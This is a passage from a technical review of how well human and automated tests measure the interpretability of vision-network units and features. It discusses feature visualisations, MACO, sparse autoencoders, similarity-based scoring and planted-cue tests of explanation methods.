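| Second experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 64% | 73% |

In the first experiment, people who saw no reference images scored close to chance, so the synthetic images helped. But photographs, which the experimenters had included only as a baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The score for synthetic images differed by ten points between the two experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but photographs scored higher in every display.

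People familiar with CNNs did no better than lay people. Participants scored slightly higher on units that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Photographs have an advantage as references because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help people understand how units behave on natural images. That is a fair answer if the aim is to predict a unit's response, but less satisfactory if the aim is to find the cue it uses. If all nine reference photographs show dogs on lawns, a person who chooses a dog on a lawn over a teapot will be right whether the unit responds to fur, muzzles or grass.

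### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images can separate cues that usually appear together in photographs. For example, photographs that show a dog's eyes nearly always show its face too, whereas a visualisation might show only eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using two queries made from the same photograph.

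The test used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet. Each copy had a square patch, 90 pixels wide, in the average colour of the pixels it covered. In one copy, the patch was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, it was where the activation stayed highest. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Both copies showed the same dog on the same lawn, so recognising the dog was no longer enough, and people had to know which part of the picture affected the unit most.

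Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions and answered 18 main questions each. Four groups saw nine reference images, all of which activated the unit strongly:

- synthetic feature visualisations
- photographs
- five photographs and four visualisations
- photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit

People who saw visualisations were right on 68% of trials according to the paper's summary, or 67% counting only crowd workers. People who saw one of the other three kinds of reference were right on 66% to 67%. The fifth group, which saw no references, was right on 60% and was the only group that differed significantly from the others.

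People with no information about the unit could still make sensible guesses, and they scored 60%. Two simple rules that also ignored the references scored 63%. One was to choose the copy in which the main object remained visible, and the other was to choose the copy whose patch covered the plainer area. Of the rules that the experimenters compared with individual answers, the one that matched people's choices best kept the most eye-catching part of the picture in view.

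The gain from visualisations looks small on this scale. If people always answered correctly when they understood the unit, and otherwise matched the 60% accuracy of people without references, they would need to understand the unit on 17.5% of trials to reach 67%, because 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.175 = 0.67.

Carelessness probably does not explain the low scores. The two first authors, who had designed the task, answered the same questions and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd. The blurred photographs showed people which part of each reference mattered, yet helped no more than ordinary photographs did. Knowing where to look in the references was evidently not enough for people to find the corresponding part of a new picture.

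Even someone who understood a unit perfectly might find some trials hard, because a square patch can hide half of the relevant feature, or several features at once. People tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. They also did much better on some units, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black, than on others, and did clearly worse than chance on one. The average of 67% therefore includes some units that people could predict well and many that they could hardly predict at all.

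### Larger networks and slightly harder questions

GoogLeNet dates from the mid-2010s, and newer networks might have units that are easier to understand, for two reasons. Networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's, and larger networks have more units, so each unit might need to represent fewer unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used Borowski and colleagues' task to test nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

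The experimenters chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the ordinary ViT were harder. Networks that were more accurate, or whose decisions most resembled people's, were no easier to predict. With synthetic references, scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

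Photographs again helped people more than visualisations did for every network on which the experimenters compared the two. They did not use the available method for visualising ViTs because they found one of its steps hard to justify. Visualisations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped less than photographs but much more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from adversarially trained networks have a larger effect on people.

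The settings for making visualisations had mostly been tuned on GoogLeNet, which could put other networks at a disadvantage. Zimmermann and colleagues automatically adjusted the most important settings for each network, but they could not revisit every choice. The results for photographs do not depend on these settings, and they showed no benefit of scale either.

The more troubling result is that people did much worse when the queries were slightly less extreme. In the main experiment, the queries were the ImageNet photographs that activated a unit most and least. For ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, the experimenters also tried less extreme photographs, beginning with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, yet people scored close to chance with synthetic references, and their scores with photographic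 references also dropped sharply.

The test might have been unfair if each unit responded to one kind of picture at the very top of its range and to another kind just below. The distribution of activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top to suggest this. But a unit could respond to different things at different strengths without producing a second peak, so the possibility remains. Either way, references from the extreme end of the range gave people little idea of how the unit responded to most photographs, including many that activated it strongly.

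### A method for deeper networks

Poor visualisations might be caused by the method used to make them. When Fel and colleagues applied the method of Olah and colleagues to a ViT, the images contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Fel and colleagues developed an alternative called magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO).

MACO treats an image as a sum of waves of brightness, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so MACO fixes every magnitude at its average in ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases to raise the unit's activation. It can move the waves to form shapes, but it cannot fill the image with unnaturally strong fine detail. An optional mask makes parts of the image transparent if they mattered little during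 this process.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the occlusion task. They first ran a pilot with 42 people using the original rule for placing the patches. People who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one of the two patches often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious. In the main experiment, they moved that patch to another object in the photograph or to a different part of the same object. This is a better control because people had to choose between two parts of the picture that might matter.

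They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for analysis. Each person saw visualisations from the older method, from MACO with the mask, from MACO without it, or none. The questions were about units in the output layers of VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT.

Compared with no visualisations, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. If people would otherwise get a question right half the time, these increases would raise that to about 67% and 72%. Both versions also did significantly better than the older method. Excluding only people with low scores raised the averages, but probably most in the groups where people guessed most, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created MACO's advantage. The ViT was harder to predict than the two CNNs.

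Although the older method did not differ significantly from no visualisations, its estimated effect was close to that in the 2021 study. Fel and colleagues' figures imply that the older method multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, and the rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 study corresponds to a factor of about 1.35. The studies used different networks and patches, so the agreement may be partly luck, but neither gives a reason to think that the older method is useless or that it helps very much.

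The MACO experiment did not include a group that saw photographs as references, so it does not show whether MACO is better than photographs, which had matched or beaten the older method. The units also stood for whole categories such as peacock, hot dog and broccoli, so once a visualisation made people think of broccoli, they only needed to choose the copy in which the broccoli was visible. A group shown the written word "broccoli" might have done just as well, but there was no such group. The experiment shows that MACO's images convey a category better than the older ones, but not whether they help with intermediate units, which have no name to guess.

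Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on a misleading cue, an informative visualisation may have to look less natural than MACO allows.

### Finding the answer by elimination

The task of Borowski and colleagues shows people images that activate a unit weakly as well as images that activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, noticed that the weak images can reveal the answer. In their example, the weak images show corn. If one of the query images also shows corn, a person can conclude that the unit is not a corn detector and choose the other query without knowing what the unit does respond to.

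To measure the effect of this strategy, they repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, two of the networks in the 2023 study. They replaced the photographs that strongly activated each unit with photographs from the middle of its range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, but kept the weak references. The mid-range photographs contain almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50% if the task measured only their understanding of the unit.

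For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For the ViT, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Both results were significantly above chance, so the strategy works for both networks, but it works better for ResNet-50.

Borowski and colleagues could not have seen this in their control condition, because people in it saw no references and so had nothing to eliminate. There were hints of it, though, since scores tended to rise when the display included weak references, and three participants said these images had been important to their decisions.

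The control matters most for comparisons between networks. The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the ViT. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's new baseline, the ranking reversed, with a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the ViT.

Subtraction is only one way to make the correction, though. A higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. Suppose that people recognise what the unit responds to on a share *q* of trials, and rely on elimination for the rest. If *b* is the score from elimination alone, then

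score = q + (1 − q)b, so q = (score − b) / (1 − b)

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline from the control (b) | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Share of trials on which people recognise the feature (q) | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this calculation, the two networks are practically equal. The baselines are also uncertain by about two points in either direction, which is large compared with the difference of only three or four points between the corrected gains. The control casts doubt on ResNet-50's lead, but it is weak evidence that the ViT is easier to understand. The 2023 study may well be right in its broader conclusion that larger networks are not clearly easier to predict, but small differences between its networks mean little without a baseline for each one.

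The baseline could also overstate how often people used elimination in the original task, because the baseline's strong references were useless and left people no other strategy. When the strong references were informative, people might have looked at the weak images only if they were still unsure. Unlike simple subtraction, the formula allows for this.

Elimination does not account for the advantage of photographs over visualisations, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong reference and no weak ones. It might still contribute, since a photograph of corn is easier to rule out than a synthetic image made to activate a unit weakly. The occlusion studies also avoid the problem, because they used only references that activate the unit strongly. Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two queries when they later compared six transformers.

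### Whether the network processes visualisations like photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined feature visualisations without human observers. They reasoned that if the visualisation for "cat" shows what makes a network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do as the network processes it. They tested this on the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known category.

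For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They then put the result on a scale with two natural reference points:

similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its category, s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same category, and s_diff that between photographs of different categories. For example, if these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the similarity would be 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that the visualisation for "cat" resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than airplane photographs do.

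The similarity was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in the early layers, which respond to simple patterns. But the mismatch extended into middle layers, some of which supposedly respond to parts of objects. A picture that captured a cat's paws and ears should have activated the same units in those layers as a photograph of a cat.

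The rise in the last layers is only weak evidence for the method, because the program had built each visualisation to activate a unit in the final layer. Geirhos and colleagues add that different processing can produce similar activations in a late layer, as happened with the metamers of Feather and colleagues.

They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The result does not fully support this, because a visualisation can show the right cue in an unusual style. A pencil drawing of a cat might also produce middle-layer activations unlike those for a photograph, even if the network recognised the cat by its ears in both. Running drawings and cut-out objects through the same check would show how much of the mismatch comes from style. Without that comparison, the result is a good reason to distrust a visualisation, but it does not prove that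 the cue shown is wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues also demonstrated that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show patterns unrelated to its units' normal behaviour.

### What a maximum reveals about a unit

A visualisation shows roughly which images activate a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues asked how much anyone can infer from this about the unit's activation on other images. They assumed an ideal visualisation, which gives the exact images that produce the highest and lowest activation, and the activation for each.

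An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose that two units respond to ears and fur, whose strengths in an image are *e* and *h*, each between 0 and 1:

unit A = 0.9e + 0.1h

unit B = 0.1e + 0.9h

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when ears and fur are both at full strength, and their minimum of 0 when both are absent. Their ideal visualisations are therefore identical, and show a furry ear. But for a picture with ears and no fur, unit A's activation is 0.9 and unit B's is 0.1. Nobody could tell from the visualisation which activation to expect, because it shows both cues but not their weights.

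The theorem generalises this. A person who knows only the highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, can always guess the value halfway between them. The error is then never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of interpreting a visualisation can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit and any method of interpreting its visualisation, another possible unit has the same visualisation and a largest error at least this big. Assuming that the network was trained in the ordinary way does not help. They also considered simpler functions and easier questions.

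| What is known about the function | Can a visualisation reliably predict the activation, exactly or approximately? | Can it reliably show whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
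| It changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Even the linear units in the ear and fur example are too complicated to predict from two known points, because they have two inputs. With one input, the two points would determine the whole line.

The theorem is about guarantees, so visualisations can still often help in practice. Training may rarely produce the unit that would make a given interpretation fail. People also make assumptions, for example that a unit that responds strongly to a dog's face will respond somewhat to half of it. The prediction experiments show that such assumptions are right often enough for people to score above chance. The assumptions are less reliable slightly below the top of a unit's range, where people did much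 worse. Photographs chosen for their strong activation have the same weakness, because they too come only from the top of the range, and scores with them also fell on the harder queries.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. They advise using visualisations together with photographs from the dataset, though they caution that even the combination may mislead. They also suggest building networks with a simpler structure, for which visualisations could come with stronger guarantees. For the cow classifier, a visualisation full of grass would be a good reason to suspect that a unit responds to grass. The next step would be to replace the grass in real photographs and measure the unit's activation again.

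## Human tests of sparse-autoencoder features and automatic substitutes for observers

In the experiments with feature visualisations, people tried to predict the responses of single units, and for some units they could hardly do so. The explanations may have been poor, but some units may also respond to several unrelated patterns, in which case the photographs that activate them most strongly have nothing in common for people to find. Researchers have therefore begun to test people on combinations of units. Some have also replaced the people with programs, which can judge millions of units.

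### Recovering patterns from mixed units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more patterns than it has units, so many of its units each help represent several patterns. The invented layer below has two units and represents three patterns.

| Pattern in the image | Activation of unit 1 | Activation of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 |

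The strongest photographs for unit 1 show stripes or fur, and no single description fits both. Yet the two activations together identify each pattern.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such patterns. It converts a layer's activations *a* into a longer list of feature activations *z*, sets all but a few of them to zero, and rebuilds the original activations from the rest:

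a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here *d*ⱼ is the combination of units that represents feature *j*. Training adjusts the features until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. In the invented layer, an autoencoder that may use only one feature at a time can't rebuild (1, 1) from stripes or wheels alone, so it needs a separate feature for fur. An image with both stripes and wheels would also produce (1, 1), and the autoencoder would wrongly encode that image as fur. The method therefore works best when few patterns occur at once.

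A sparse-autoencoder feature has an activation for every image, so experimenters can collect the photographs that activate it most strongly and test people on the feature as they would on a unit.

### Units compared with dictionary elements

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three online experiments to test whether such combinations are easier to understand than units. Of the 481 people they recruited, 392 passed the quality checks. The researchers found the combinations with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. Both methods rebuild activations from a list of combinations, called a dictionary, but non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers. The researchers chose this method because the activations they studied are never negative and because sparse autoencoders are sensitive to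 their training settings. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about sparse autoencoders.

For each of 80 units per network, the experimenters took the 300 photographs that activated it most and computed a dictionary of ten elements from the whole layer's activations. They paired the unit with the element that was strongest in the largest number of those photographs. People did the two-choice task of Borowski and colleagues. One group saw photographs chosen for the units, and the other saw photographs chosen for the dictionary elements.

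| Experiment | Units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, weak references matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, weak references matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments matched the categories of the weak references to those of the strong ones as far as possible, to stop people from finding the answer by elimination. The advantage of dictionary elements on ResNet-50 then grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so elimination is unlikely to explain it. However, Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and thought the matching had only partly worked.

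The pairing rule may have favored the dictionary elements over the units, because each element was the most common of ten candidates, while the unit was not selected from several. If a unit responds to both stripes and fur, the rule keeps the more common pattern and drops the other. The photographs are then more uniform, but people learn about only part of what the unit does. Testing all ten elements would show how many of them are clear.

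Dictionary elements from deeper layers were easier to recognise, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16. The correlations for units were 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth. The evidence is weaker in VGG16, since the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 is small for 80 units.

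Comparisons of networks also depend on whether they use units or dictionary elements. ResNet-50 scored higher than VGG16 with dictionary elements, but not with units. ResNet-50's dictionary elements were spread over more units than VGG16's, as one would expect if superposition were more common in ResNet-50.

Methods other than sparse or non-negative dictionaries may also improve on units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than the units of AlexNet.

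### Clicking on a feature and naming it

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues showed that participants could use elimination in the two-choice task. They replaced it with two other tasks and used real sparse autoencoders. They tested six ViTs. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from category labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

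The autoencoders had ten times as many features as the layer had units (3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others) and used 38 at a time. The experimenters picked one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and tested the three features that contributed most to its classification. This gave 1,677 trials per network and about 5,900 different features overall.

As hints about each feature, people saw a MACO visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of those photographs. The heatmaps came from RISE, an attribution method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the feature. In the clicking task, people saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. In the naming task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses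 from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

To score a click, the experimenters made a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value below the average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If 80% of pixels are below the average, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75, and one at the 60th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

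A person who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5*m* rather than 0.5, where *m* is the probability that a random click falls below the average value. In the example, this gives 0.35. Clicks below the average value score 0.25 on average, and the others score 0.75. The chance score is lower for heatmaps with a small bright spot than for even ones, so scores are not quite comparable across features. This probably puts networks with compact features at a disadvantage, so it is unlikely to explain their high scores.

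People don't click at random. Features that matter for classifying a photograph are often on its main object, so someone who ignored the hints and clicked on the object might do well. The experiment didn't measure this, because it had no group that saw only the new photograph. In the earlier occlusion task, people without references did better than chance.

The naming task has two scores, plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, CLIP compared each description with small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the heatmap was brightest. For agreement, a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table gives each network's median scores, with clicks as percentages, and its average confidence.

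| Network | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored significantly lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Colin and colleagues attribute this to the way foundation models are trained. But ViT-S, which learned from labels as ViT-B did, was as far behind ViT-B on the clicking task as CLIP and DINOv3 were. The test also favored the supervised networks, because it used ImageNet photographs and features that help tell ImageNet's categories apart. Foundation models may have clear features for things that ImageNet's labels do not cover.

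The best and worst networks differ by only 0.021 in average plausibility score, while unrelated descriptions and images score 0.19 on average. In one example, describing a feature as "stingray's bulging eyes" instead of "stingray" raised the score by about 0.03. Scoring with six other image-text models still put ViT-B first and SigLIP last among the five networks of similar size, so the ranking does not depend on using CLIP.

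### Compact features and misplaced confidence

The best predictor of a network's scores was locality, the degree to which a feature's heatmap is concentrated in a small area. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement, probably because people can see which part of the picture to consider when the bright area is small and otherwise have to guess what the bright regions have in common. Neither a network's accuracy on ImageNet nor its performance at outlining objects significantly predicted its scores.

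The other predictor was how often networks agreed with people about which objects are broadly similar. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, discuss this result for the clicking task, which 228 people completed. They used existing data from odd-one-out tests, in which people see three images and pick the one least like the other two. The coarse version shows different kinds of object, and the fine version tests smaller visual differences. Networks made the same choice as people on 41% to 51% of coarse trials and 84% to 88% of fine ones, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Coarse agreement correlated with clicking scores at 0.84 (p = 0.04), but fine agreement did not predict them (−0.41, p = 0.42).

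With only six networks, these correlations are fragile. The coarse correlation is 0.77 when calculated from the networks' ranks instead of their exact scores, which is not statistically significant for six cases. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* also reports more than 30 correlations, so we would expect one or two to fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The fine scores barely differed between networks, so they could predict little. Training a network to agree with people's coarse judgements and then repeating the clicking task would test whether such agreement makes features clearer.

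People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the study, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). This may be because people judge by how much the nine photographs resemble one another. If all nine show stingrays, "stingray" seems a safe answer, and people may pay too little attention to heatmaps that highlight only the eyes. Since people can feel sure of an explanation they have misunderstood, asking them whether it is clear cannot replace testing whether they understand it.

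### A heatmap as the answer key

The clicking study uses RISE heatmaps as some of its hints, to determine which clicks are correct, and to measure locality. A high score therefore shows that people can predict a RISE heatmap after seeing nine others. If RISE highlighted whole dogs for a feature that responded only to their muzzles, a click on a dog's back would count as correct.

To check this, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second attribution method, HSIC, which measures how strongly the feature's activation depends on whether each part of the image is hidden.

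| Network | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

They conclude that the broad order holds, and ViT-B remains first. But its lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.71, which is not significant for six networks (p = 0.11). The low scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 do not seem to depend on RISE, but the claim that CLIP and DINOv3 are harder to understand than ViT-B is much less secure.

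The check also can't detect errors that the two methods share. Both hide parts of the image and record the effect, so a feature that responds to the unnatural edges of the hidden areas could mislead both. The naming task provides some independent support because agreement between descriptions can be scored without a heatmap, although people had still seen the RISE heatmaps as hints.

The autoencoder gives each feature an activation at every patch, so a person's clicks could be checked against these activations without any attribution method. However, patches in a ViT exchange information, so a feature may be active at one patch because of something in another. A more direct test would hide the area the person clicked and, separately, an equally large area elsewhere. If the person had found the right place, hiding it should reduce the feature's activation more than hiding the other area.

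### Replacing people with a similarity model

The 2023 comparison of nine networks cost about $12,000, mostly because people had to judge each unit. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had proposed a computed index of interpretability and looked to people's answers in the two-choice task to validate it. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task itself. Their program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and that its developers had adjusted to match human ratings. For each query *q*, the program calculates

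Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

The probability that it picks the right query is then

P = σ(α × [Δ(strong query) − Δ(weak query)])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and α controls how sharply the program responds to a difference. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of P over 20 trials with different images.

The experimenters set α using 5% of the units that people had judged in 2023. Across all those units, the machine scores correlated with people's scores at 0.80. The highest correlation to be expected was about 0.82, because only about 30 people had judged each unit. To test the method's predictions on new units, the experimenters chose the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 people on them. People did better on the high-scoring units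 than on the low-scoring ones, and the correlation across the new units was 0.85.

This is strong evidence that the program predicts how well people will do on this task. The program made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

The program also has the task's faults, including that it can answer by elimination. Suppose the strong references are useless and both queries have a similarity of 0.4 to them. The weak query resembles the weak references (0.6), but the strong query does not (0.3). Then Δ is 0.1 for the strong query and −0.2 for the weak one. If α is 5, for illustration, the program picks the right query with a probability of 82%, although it has no information about what the unit responds to. Running the program with mid-range references,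 as Colin and colleagues did with people, would give every unit its own baseline with little extra work.

DreamSim also compares whole images, so, like people, it can pick the right photograph without separating cues that appear together, such as a dog's fur and the grass around it.

An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. A good score therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem with text. Scores from an untrained network of the same design are a useful control.

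Zimmermann and colleagues also tried the program on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders brought no clear improvement in one layer of GoogLeNet, whose units already averaged 0.91, but they raised the average in a layer of ResNet-50 from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. Autoencoders may help mainly where the original units are hard to understand.

The conference abstract *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes two odd-one-out tests that also use similarity models such as DreamSim. The first measures whether the images that most strongly activate a unit or feature look alike. The second measures how varied a set of features is, because an autoencoder could otherwise score well with many near-copies of one clear feature. The abstract reports no comparison with people on either test. It relies on the similarity models' training on human judgements, which is weaker support than the experiment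 with 236 people.

Altered images can separate cues that always occur together in photographs, which similarity between photographs can't do. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching features changed. For autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2, increasing the number of features sometimes worsened the match between features and attributes.

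### Features that affect the answer

People may understand a feature perfectly even if the network's answer does not depend on it. Both human studies addressed this by estimating each feature's importance as its activation multiplied by the gradient of the category's score:

importance = zⱼ × ∂score/∂zⱼ

If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the score for "traffic light", its importance is 3. In a linear classifier, removing the feature would lower the score by exactly 3. The classifier would still answer "traffic light" if its score had been 4 higher than the next category's and the feature did not affect the other scores.

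*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* used this measure as a check after choosing the dictionary elements. The elements were about as important as the units they were paired with in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG16. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used importance to select the features people saw, which kept features with little effect on the classifier out of the trials.

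Colin and colleagues had trained that linear classifier on top of each network. This was a reasonable way to treat the six networks alike, since the DINO models do not classify images by themselves. But the importance scores apply to the added classifier, and another use of the same network might depend on different features.

Colin and colleagues also excluded features that were active on more than 10% of patches, about 7 to 90 per network, even though such features could have a large effect on the classifier's answer. The autoencoders failed to reproduce between 10% and 29% of the variation in the activations, so the features people saw did not include anything the classifier used from that remainder.

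A feature's importance measures how much it contributes to the classifier's answer, but does not identify the cue that activates it. Identifying the cue still requires a test with altered photographs, which should measure both the feature's activation and the classifier's answer.

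## Testing explanations on networks whose cue is already known

Changing a photograph can show which cue activates a feature, but only if someone has already thought of that cue. Explanations are meant to help when nobody has. They are hard to check on an ordinary network, because nobody knows which cues it uses. *UNBOX* (2026), a method that describes in words what a classifier responds to, linked the category "space bar" to typing in general, whether or not the key was visible. *UNBOX* interprets such results as links the classifier has learned. That may be true here, but a faulty method could produce the same description for a classifier that responds to the key.

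A common workaround is to score heatmaps against the location of the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks and uses this approach for one of its measures. But a heatmap that correctly showed a network's reliance on grass would score lower. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that determine the right label from those that influence the network's answer, and judges explanations by the latter.

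Agreement between attribution methods, such as the two that Colin and colleagues used to score clicks, can't replace a known answer either. Researchers therefore choose a cue and plant it by training a network on images in which they have tied it to one category.

### Planting a cue and checking that the network uses it

A full planted-cue test has four steps:

1. Add a cue to the training images of one category and train a network on them.
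2. Change the cue in new images to confirm that the network uses it.
3. Train a control network without the cue and confirm that it ignores the cue.
4. Show people explanations of both networks, without telling them which is which, and count how often they report the cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to sort X-rays of hands by stage of bone development. In one version, every X-ray from before puberty carried a hospital tag, which has no medical meaning. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the cue, they took images that had no tag and that the network had assigned to other categories, added the tag, and calculated

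spurious score = images that switch to the tag's category / all images tested

A network counted as using the cue if it scored above 0.85. A control network had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every category.

This is a conflict test, since the hand and the tag indicate different categories. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by the same group, instead tested whether the cue was sufficient on its own. The group trained a CNN on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest, then showed it the backgrounds with no animals. The CNN chose the category paired with the background 97% of the time. Both tests show that a good explanation should include the planted cue, but they don't rule out that the network also uses other features, so a heatmap that also highlights part of the bird is not necessarily wrong.

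Counting changed answers can mislead when the planted cue is weak. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used a program to draw two imaginary animals made of blocks, so they could change one attribute without changing anything else. The animals differ in the position of their legs, and the researchers made colour a second, weaker cue.

| Attribute changed | Answers that changed | Share of the score change that the attribute explains (R²) |
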